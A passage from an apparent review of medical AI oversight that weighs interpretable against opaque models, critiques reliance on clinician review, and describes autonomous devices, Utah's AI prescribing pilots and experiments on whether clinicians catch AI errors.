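The observed risks were somewhat higher than predicted at every score of 1 or more, but the average calibration error of 4.0% met the researchers' target of less than 5%. A randomly chosen patient who had a seizure would score higher than one who did not about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. The study compared this result with the score's performance in the original patients, not with an opaque model, so it does not show whether the score is less accurate than an opaque model.

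An interpretable score still needs validation for each new use. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the score on short recordings at a hospital in Taiwan, most lasting 20 to 30 minutes. Seizures followed within a day in 12% of cases with a score of 1 and in all cases with a score of 4 or more, although there were only five. Reading the form also does not show whether the person who read the EEG recognised the patterns correctly, and a missing point may only mean that nobody recorded the finding.

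### Accepting some loss of accuracy

Rudin mostly denies that interpretability reduces accuracy. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability even where it does reduce accuracy. They are responding to London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

One argument for interpretable models is that clinicians may be more willing to use them. In interviews cited for this argument, some pathologists wanted a tool to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. For the second group, knowing why the tool picked an area may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. If clinicians avoid a model because they cannot understand it, patients get no benefit from its accuracy. Developers then have a practical reason to prefer an interpretable model, even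 if the clinicians' preference is a prejudice. This reason would disappear if clinicians became comfortable with opaque models.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's other main reason is that better predictions do not automatically improve care, because clinicians have to interpret them and act on them. Experts in a task often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Research they cite links this "algorithm aversion" to algorithms that users see as opaque.

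An interpretable model that detects fewer emergencies than an opaque one could still lead to more responses if clinicians act on its alerts more often. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) describes a hypothetical opaque model that detects 85% of impending cardiac arrests and an interpretable one that detects 75%. Suppose clinicians act on 70% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 90% of the interpretable model's. Out of 100 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, they would respond to about 60 with the opaque model and about 68 with the interpretable one. The interpretable model leads to more responses whenever the opaque model's response rate is less than 88% of its own. The response rates here are invented, and real ones would need to be measured in studies of clinicians at work. Clinicians who trust a model more may also act on more of its false alarms.

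Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reject the rule that the more accurate model should always be preferred, but they do not want to ban opaque models. They also acknowledge evidence against their view. Members of two citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

### A moderate defence of post hoc explanations

Rudin proposes building interpretable models from the start instead of opaque ones. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025 preprint of their 2026 article), Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring argue that explanations added to an opaque model can still help, even as approximations. They acknowledge a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models.

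They reply that colleagues rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. Scientists also learn from idealised models they know to be literally false.

Clinicians can also combine post hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover who built the model, what choices they made and how they tried to avoid bias. Information about the model's reliability and known weaknesses can further strengthen the clinician's justification. To limit overreliance, developers could make clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's, or make them wait 30 seconds for the output.

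The comparison with human experts shows that an explanation can be useful without being exact, but not that any particular explanation method helps clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring cite experiments with mixed results, and they present explanations as one measure among several, alongside training for clinicians and monitoring after release.

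### What validation can miss

Cinà and colleagues argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of medical AI. They fear that, because a model has passed its tests, clinicians could be left carrying out its recommendations without being able to question them.

Trials often enrol patients who differ from those in ordinary practice, and their results can soon go out of date. An AI model can spread quickly through hospitals and become less reliable when its input data change, so somebody has to notice problems that the trials did not cover. If an explanation shows that a model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, a clinician can discount that output and report it, and several such reports may expose a wider fault. Explanations could also help developers discard an implausible model before they spend money on a trial.

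Cinà and colleagues see explanations as a supplement to trials and think that the need for them varies. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of a scan may not need any, while a model that predicts complications may need them. They also doubt that explanation techniques are mature enough for regulators to make them a firm requirement. They identify a real gap in validation, but an explanation that gives a plausible but false reason for an output could hide a fault.

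Mangalam and Kiyono argue that an opaque model trained on one population may fail unnoticed in another until it harms patients. They describe a sepsis model that flags a patient who looks stable. The model may be responding to early changes in the patient's vital signs, or to a medication list that resembles those of septic patients in the training data. The clinician cannot tell which from the model's average accuracy. Early changes in vital signs are more likely than patterns in prescribing or record-keeping to mean the same thing at another hospital.

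They therefore want methods to capture the biological mechanism as well as predict the outcome. This is easier to check in a model that people can read, but such a model may still get the mechanism wrong. An electrocardiogram's QT interval, for example, shortens as the heart beats faster, so clinicians use a corrected value to judge the risk of dangerous heart rhythms. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, while Fridericia's uses the cube root. At 100 beats a minute, a measured interval of 350 milliseconds becomes about 452 with Bazett's and 415 with Fridericia's. A medical student could follow either calculation, but clinicians often accept the machine's number without knowing which formula produced it.

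Some of Mangalam and Kiyono's evidence is weak. They cite an algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. An interpretable model trained to predict costs could have made the same mistake, and developers could have questioned the use of costs without following the model's calculations. They also claim that most COVID-19 prediction models failed outside their training contexts, but the study they cite is of a sepsis model. Interpretable models can also fail without warning, as the seizure score would if its predicted risks stopped matching a hospital's patients. Their main advantage is that people can more easily work out what went wrong and fix it.

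Mangalam and Kiyono accept an opaque model only if developers have seriously tried and failed to build an interpretable one, and the opaque model performs substantially better. Researchers must also probe its behaviour before deployment. They could change one input at a time, identify what would reverse a prediction, and look for patterns among the patients for whom its predictions are wrong.

### Images and free text

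Rudin's claim about accuracy is much harder to defend for images and free text. A points score works because each item means something to a clinician, which is not true of a single pixel. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that interpretable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems.

For images, Rudin proposes a type of neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. To identify a bird, it might match the head to one prototype and the throat to another, then add up the weighted similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are steps in the model's own calculation, not an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were derived from, although they were harder to train.

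That evidence dates from 2018 and 2019, and her worked example uses an image of a sparrow, not a medical scan. A person also cannot fully follow how the network measures the similarity of two image parts, because it learns that measure from the data. A radiologist might see which parts of two scans the network matched but not know what in those parts it responded to, which is the interpretability gap Holm describes for heat maps. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, so researchers can disagree about whether such a network qualifies.

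Another approach is to turn the image or text into meaningful variables and then apply a simple model. The seizure score does this with EEG recordings. A trained reader identifies the patterns, and the score is the sum of their points. Rudin's electrical grid project used free-text repair records as well as tables. This approach keeps the final calculation open to inspection, but it takes expert time and loses any information that the variables do not capture. If a neural network identifies the patterns instead, that step becomes opaque. The approach also does not help with tasks whose output is free text, such as drafting a discharge summary, and Rudin offers no interpretable model for them.

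Recent writers on this question accept that opaque models can be more accurate, but they do not measure the difference for images or free text. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring write that transparent models can struggle to match opaque ones. Cinà and colleagues would weigh any loss of accuracy case by case, and they cite an interpretable stroke model that matched the most accurate alternatives. Mangalam and Kiyono accept that interpretable methods may be unable to solve some problems, but their ten-point difference in detecting cardiac arrest is hypothetical. They also write in one place that pneumonia researchers accepted a loss of performance, and in another that the same research matched opaque models.

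Rudin's weaker policy proposal would help fill this gap in the evidence by requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task. Developers would then have to try building an interpretable model, and a hospital could see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing one.

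## The case against relying on a clinician to check each output

A clinician usually has to decide whether to act on each result from a model, be it opaque or interpretable. Some critics think this check is the weakest of the three safeguards and that health systems rely on it too heavily, but they disagree about the remedy. One group would require developers and health systems to do more to prevent and detect errors, while the other would let well-tested models act alone on narrow tasks.

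### Why a reviewer may not correct errors

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this policy rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians can look after patients and reliably correct the errors of complex AI systems at the same time.

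In one example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a legal claim if the tool turns out to be right.

The paperwork and legal risk of overriding a model can stop clinicians from correcting an error even when they suspect one. Suppose an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm and a delayed cancer diagnosis as 4. Overriding the flag is then better for the patient whenever the endocrinologist is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. If the paperwork adds half a unit to overriding, and the risk of a lawsuit raises a delayed diagnosis to 8, the endocrinologist's threshold rises to about 94%. An endocrinologist who is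 90% sure that the lump is harmless would then order the biopsy anyway. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the detection rate, which counts only errors that clinicians both notice and correct, depends on incentives as well as attention. Experiments in which clinicians can override the model without paperwork or legal risk may therefore overestimate the detection rate.

Clinicians also have limited time to check outputs. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review that summarises the BMJ article, notes that clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day across several patients. If a doctor sees 20 patients and three AI tools each produce one output per patient, checking each output for a minute would take an hour. Most clinicians also lack the technical and statistical training to examine how a model works. A language model can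 also produce a fluent explanation that hides a factual error.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and either take over or call someone more experienced when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators who rarely do the work themselves also lose the skills they need to take over.

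Clinical review shares some features with monitoring a control room. AHRQ describes a shift in the clinician's role from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs. A radiologist who mostly approves a model's correct readings gets less practice at finding tumours than one who reads every scan, and seldom finds anything to correct. As the model improves, its errors become rarer and monitoring becomes harder. The comparison is imperfect, because a clinician who edits a drafted letter has to read it rather than just wait for an alarm.

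In the Lancet paper *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that lack of time, automation bias and institutional pressure often reduce review to a cursory approval, which is more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. Many clinicians in low-income and middle-income countries have very many patients and little time or diagnostic equipment. Abulibdeh and colleagues think that expecting continuous review there is unrealistic and may even increase risk.

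They are also concerned about harms that a single reviewer is unlikely to detect, especially to people in more than one disadvantaged group. Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients overall but on 10% of older women from an ethnic minority. A doctor who sees 20 such women a year would expect two errors instead of one. Even if the doctor noticed both, the difference could easily be due to chance. A hospital that pooled the results of 2,000 such patients would expect 200 errors instead of 100, and could be confident that the difference was not due to chance.

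The BMJ and Lancet articles argue from existing research, not new experiments. They give good reasons to expect clinicians to miss errors, but the size of the problem depends on detection rates, which other researchers have measured. Unreliable review could still be useful. In the earlier example, a clinician who caught only half of the model's errors reduced the error rate from 5% to 4.4%.

### Moving the burden to developers and health systems

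Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. According to the bladder cancer review, they would set up multidisciplinary AI governance committees, audit algorithms continually and involve users in system design. They also want outputs that are easier to check, and clear accountability rules that do not leave frontline doctors with all the legal liability.

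A committee could correct faults that the endocrinologist in the example cannot. It could compare a year of the tool's flags with the biopsy results, find that the tool often mistakes a certain kind of cyst for cancer, and have the developer fix the tool or the hospital switch it off. The endocrinologist would then have fewer false flags to overrule. Clearer outputs would help with the rest, for example by marking the part of the image that seems to have triggered the flag, although the marked area does not always show what the model responded to.

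Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three changes:

- **Co-reasoning.** Clinicians would treat the AI as one voice in a discussion about the patient, instead of receiving its output as a finding to approve or reject.
- **Community-owned governance.** Communities would have the authority to suspend a harmful system.
- **Institutional liability.** Legal responsibility would move from individual clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

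They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it. On this view, a hospital that buys a biased model and gives its doctors two minutes to check each output is partly responsible for the errors they miss. Co-reasoning is the hardest of the three changes to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because discussing an output takes longer than approving it and they say clinicians are already short of time. It would be more realistic for a weekly meeting about difficult cancer cases than for every alert on a busy ward.

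The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price reaches a similar conclusion about the division of labour. His *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) separates the governance of medical AI into central, local and individual parts. The FDA or national accreditation laboratories can do some of the work, hospitals have to check that a product works in their own setting, and much of the rest falls to the individual clinician. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that Price wants policymakers to reduce the clinician's share. Central oversight could be especially useful to small hospitals, which may be no better able to audit a model than their doctors are to check its outputs.

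These proposals would still leave clinicians with some checking to do. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which identifies four conditions for effective checking. Clinicians need to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. The commentary asks organisations to plan for these conditions from when they buy a system until they retire it. A hospital could check some of them before installation, for instance by comparing the time a proper review takes with the length of an appointment.

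Regulators could also ask for evidence that review works. The bladder cancer review cites an analysis of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices, of which only 8% had undergone an evaluation that included a human in the loop. Before the other devices were authorised, nobody had measured how well clinicians worked with them, even if the manufacturer expected a clinician to check the outputs.

Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* suggests a commercial reason for this reliance on review. Hardian, a consultancy that advises manufacturers, says they use the clinician to pass risk on to users and to keep their products in a lower regulatory class, which requires less evidence. Manufacturers are often vague about whether clinicians should rely on the output or first examine the patient's data independently. If a clinician relies on a wrong output, the manufacturer can say the clinician should have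 checked it.

The main limitation of moving the burden is that audits and committees may find a fault only after it has affected many patients. Better testing before release would prevent some of these errors, but clinicians would still receive some wrong outputs with little chance of recognising them. The institutional remedies also lack strong evidence. A governance committee would plausibly reduce harm, but neither the BMJ nor the Lancet article reports a trial comparing hospitals with and without one.

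### Separating the work of clinicians and models

Other critics think that clinicians and models interfere with each other when they work on the same task. The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol made this case for radiology in a 2025 editorial. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar says that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." Some follow wrong suggestions, others ignore correct ones (which he and Topol call automation neglect), and the same radiologist can do both in one day.

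They propose dividing the work between the AI and the radiologist, and describe three ways to do it. In the first, the AI does the early steps, such as collecting relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. A trauma centre might let the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight but have the doctor go first when teaching trainees.

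Only the third arrangement lets a model complete a case without a clinician. An AI screening system might clear normal scans and send only abnormal ones to a radiologist, who could then spend more time on each. This stops the radiologist from wrongly overruling the model on a normal scan, but also from spotting a tumour the model missed. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well the model can tell which cases are clear enough to handle alone. Deep networks tend to be overconfident, so hospitals would need to test that ability separately from average accuracy.

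The first two arrangements can also carry errors from one step to the next. If the AI summarises a patient's record but leaves out an earlier cancer, the radiologist may interpret a new shadow on the lung differently. Separating the tasks prevents the AI and the radiologist from giving conflicting answers to the same question, but the radiologist still depends on what the AI supplied.

Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical work, because the FDA's safety review does not cover how a product fits into a hospital's routine. Their proposal requires more validation than many current products have received, which is consistent with London's view that evidence of reliability should matter most.

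### The argument that review makes good models worse

A year later, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, 2026), by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two others, made a more ambitious argument. Emanuel and colleagues predict that AI alone will give better care than doctors, with or without AI, on five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors on all five, and they expect the gap to grow as AI improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it.

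They also argue that once AI consistently outperforms people at a task, human correction tends to make its performance worse. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports Emanuel's view that doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI recommendations. The break-even condition for review shows how this could happen. If a model errs on 5% of cases, a clinician reduces errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. At an error rate of 1% the threshold is 99 times, and at 0.1% it is 999. The clinician in the earlier example is 25 times as likely, so their review would reduce errors at the 5% rate but add errors at the two lower rates.

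Clinician review may still be worthwhile for some accurate models. Preventing one fatal overdose may justify several unnecessary calls to a pharmacy. A hospital could also limit review to cases where clinicians have information that the model lacks, which would make their overrides more likely to be right. Trials would need to compare AI alone with a clinician and AI together to determine which does better.

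Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, urges caution based on medicine's long experience with quality improvement. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* refers to Donabedian's triad, a standard scheme that judges care by its structure, processes and outcomes. Most of the five tasks in the JAMA article are processes. A model may choose the test that a guideline recommends, but the patient benefits only if somebody performs the test, reads it correctly and provides a treatment the patient can follow.

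Some people who support review today expect its value to decline. Raj Rattan is an adviser at Medical Protection, which defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (2025), he suggests that as AI improves, the clinician may introduce errors into an otherwise reliable system. For now he considers clinicians essential because AI systems remain fragile, opaque and vulnerable to bias. He expects their main task to shift from verifying outputs to interpreting them for patients, and later to enabling more autonomous systems to work safely. On this view, the case for autonomy depends on how good each model is, so a hospital could reasonably drop review for one tool and keep it for another.

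### Autonomous devices already in use

The retinal system LumineticsCore, for example, has a bounded task, which is to detect whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result return for another test in a year. The system does not choose a treatment or screen for every eye disease.

At the prevalence and accuracy measured in its pivotal trial, the results for 1,000 patients would be about as follows.

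| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Referred to a specialist | 208 | 71 | 279 |
| Told to return in a year | 30 | 691 | 721 |
| Total | 238 | 762 | 1,000 |

The specialist checks the positive results and can correct the 71 false alarms, but nobody rechecks the 30 patients whom the system wrongly clears, about 4% of those told to return in a year. Many would get another chance at the next test if they attend and their disease does not progress too quickly. For patients who would otherwise have no eye examination, the system is useful because it finds 208 people whose disease might go unnoticed. The 30 missed patients are harder to accept if a good specialist could have examined them promptly instead.

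Hardian Health cites Skin Analytics, whose software assesses images of skin lesions for signs of cancer, as proof that a manufacturer with enough evidence can tell clinicians to rely on an output instead of reviewing it. A wrongly cleared melanoma is more dangerous than a year's delay in finding many cases of retinopathy, so the same error rate would be less acceptable for assessing skin lesions than for detecting retinopathy.

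Hardian's other example is a chest X-ray tool from Oxipit that reports normal X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' worklists, while a person regularly audits a sample. It works like the case allocation that Rajpurkar and Topol describe. Oxipit is one of Hardian's clients, and Hardian does not give error rates for either product, so its examples show that autonomous use is commercially possible but not how safe it is.

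### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing autonomous AI prescribing, where a wrong output can lead directly to a patient taking the wrong drug, and has started with renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* says renewals account for roughly 80% of medication activity and that the state wants to reduce delays that leave patients without their medicines. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the Doctronic pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI checks for warning signs and drug interactions, and passes any problem to a clinician.

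Accounts differ on how much physician review must come before the AI can renew prescriptions by itself. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes review for the first 250 patients, while *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes it for the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The first requirement would average only 1.3 patients per drug across 192 drugs, so the second would give much better evidence about each kind of medicine. Dinsmore says that physicians would later check a random sample of about 10%.

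Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, while physicians were still reviewing the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the AI had gathered enough information to justify renewal.

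If the second physicians were right, about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections were unnecessary. This partly supports Emanuel's concern about doctors overruling AI, although asking for more information is less harmful than refusing a needed medicine. But the second physicians reviewed only disputed cases, so these figures leave out any renewals that the AI and the first physician both got wrong. The sample was also small, and the physicians reported the data themselves.

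Utah's second pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further and lets an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI must decide whether the patient has acne and which drug to use, whereas a renewal continues a treatment a clinician has already chosen. To limit possible harm, the pilot restricts the AI to a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

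Bruce reports in Becker's Hospital Review that physician oversight decreases as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

The pilot's size limits what it can show about rare errors. If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Both limits assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

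Utah thus relies on case-by-case review to decide when the AI can work without it. If reviewers tend to approve whatever the AI recommends, a high rate of agreement could make the AI look ready too soon. The state could get stronger evidence by having some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and by tracking whether patients' skin improved and whether they had side effects.

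### Parsons and Rodman's reply

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman agree that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that clinicians must still decide what to do next. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine. In their view, choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, so there may be no single correct answer for a model to find.

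Trials and guidelines are part of the difficulty because many patients have several diseases, live in circumstances that make a standard treatment impractical, or want something different from what the trial measured. An older patient might prefer a drug that prevents dizziness and falls to one that lowers stroke risk slightly more. Parsons and Rodman think that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation."

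They call this accountability the clinician's lasting role. Clinicians who will have to answer for a decision weigh the options differently from a system that has nothing to lose. If they expect to see the patient again, they also consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. The American Medical Association takes a similar position in a framework that Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, describes as insisting that doctors remain central to patient care. In October it added a framework on how to divide responsibility for clinical AI among the parties involved, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

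A personal stake in the outcome does not always improve a decision. The endocrinologist in the BMJ example has a strong one, and fear of a lawsuit could lead to a biopsy the patient does not need. Patients can also tell an AI their goals, so that information need not come from a clinician. The clinician's role in answering for the result, which Parsons and Rodman raise, is harder to replace, because a company can pay compensation but cannot sit down with the patient and reconsider the plan as a doctor can.

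Their argument applies more strongly to some tasks than others. Whether a frail patient should start chemotherapy depends heavily on what that patient values. Patients' values matter much less in deciding whether a retinal photograph shows more than mild retinopathy, and nearly everyone who has the disease should see a specialist. Acne treatment falls in between, since patients may differ in how much irritation they will tolerate for clearer skin.

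Parsons and Rodman also argue that clinicians own a decision only if they have thought it through themselves and have something to lose if it goes wrong. Routine sign-off may not meet this standard, since a doctor who approves 60 outputs in a few minutes may be legally responsible for all of them without having reasoned about any. By the same standard, a doctor who accepts an autonomous retinal result and then spends the appointment discussing treatment with the patient may own the decision more fully than one who quickly signs off on both the result and the treatment.

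## Do clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Routine sign-off protects patients only if clinicians catch enough of the model's errors. Researchers test this by giving clinicians outputs known to be wrong. Several such studies appeared in 2026, and in most of them clinicians let through a large share of the errors. The share varied widely with the kind of error.

### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

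*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual medical resources. The researchers gave half of the physicians error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

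The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. On a broader score that also gave credit for weighing the evidence and choosing sensible next steps, the error-free group averaged 84.9% and the other group 73.3%.

These averages understate the harm in the cases with planted errors, because the second group had sound advice in the other three cases. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with errors. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never read the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial shows that wrong advice did harm, but not how often physicians who read it spotted the error.

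Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. Physicians might have done just as badly if a colleague or a textbook had made the same mistakes. The trial had no such comparison group, so it cannot show whether physicians deferred to the machine or just believed a plausible claim.

The objection matters most for the choice of remedy, because a warning about AI may do little for physicians who would believe the same claim from anyone. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes another trial that lends some support to the objection, in which well-written but fabricated research abstracts persuaded acute care physicians. If the physicians took the abstracts for ordinary research, deference to AI cannot explain why they believed them. The objection does less to defend clinician review, because the proposal depends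 on reviewers catching the model's errors, regardless of why they might miss them.

### Errors in generated text

Junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information that GPT-4o had generated, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in September, and the physician Sam Ashoo (2026) reports its results in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might have caught more.

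According to Ashoo, a physician checking an AI answer has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, that the model has interpreted them properly, and that its conclusion follows from them for this patient. Suppose a model recommends a drug for a patient with kidney failure and cites a real trial that excluded such patients. The model's summary of the trial may be accurate, so the physician would find the error only by looking up whom the trial enrolled. A physician who does this for every recommendation repeats much of the work that the model was supposed to save.

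In one trial, clinicians caught some kinds of model error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 153 children in a paediatric emergency department were randomised to have their discharge documents assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts and removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the record, but they corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

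A clinician who has just examined a child is likely to notice a symptom the child never had. But a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look normal. "CP", for example, can stand for chest pain or cerebral palsy, and a doctor skimming the draft may not check the original note. The sample is small and comes from one hospital, but the gap between 82% and 27% is too large to attribute to chance alone.

Assessors judged none of the discrepancies in the final records to be serious, and parents in both groups understood the documents about equally well. The missed errors therefore did little apparent harm in this trial, although it did not follow the children's health after discharge. Most of the drafts had been edited, but most of the wrong abbreviations remained, so a hospital cannot judge the quality of review by counting edits.

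### A classifier that gets steadily worse

Clinicians may also fail to notice when a model that used to work well has stopped working. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI classifier. The researchers told participants that the classifier had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

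The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The classifier was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they rejected its output. Guessing at random would have given 50%, and anyone who realised the classifier was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time.

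Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the classifier's. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the experiment, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the classifier had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

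Schlicker and colleagues describe all the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Experience made no detectable difference to the results. The participants had no patient in front of them and little other information, which probably made errors harder to spot than in a clinic. On the other hand, few real models would fall from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. A slower decline would give clinicians more time to notice, but accuracy would change little from week to week.

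### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians could in principle discover a model's errors by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

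In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The 105 physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They also rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

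The physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 14 of the 30 others would recover, because more of the first group received the drug. To see that the labels made no difference, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

Even that comparison would have left a careful physician unsure. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, equal observed recovery rates could be consistent with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points, so some reluctance to abandon the AI's labels was reasonable. Pooling the patients of all 105 physicians would cut this margin to about 3 points, which supports the argument that a hospital can find a systematic error more easily than a single doctor can.

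The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at an average of 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the correct answer was zero. Chance alone could not plausibly explain a rating of 68, which is close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have overlooked how many patients recovered without treatment. People make this mistake without AI too, but the mistake does not explain why the physicians rated the drug higher for patients labeled "highly sensitive".

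Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and gave them no other information, such as a medical history. Many physicians probably assumed it had passed validation, as they would with a new system at work.

### How often pathologists adopted a wrong output

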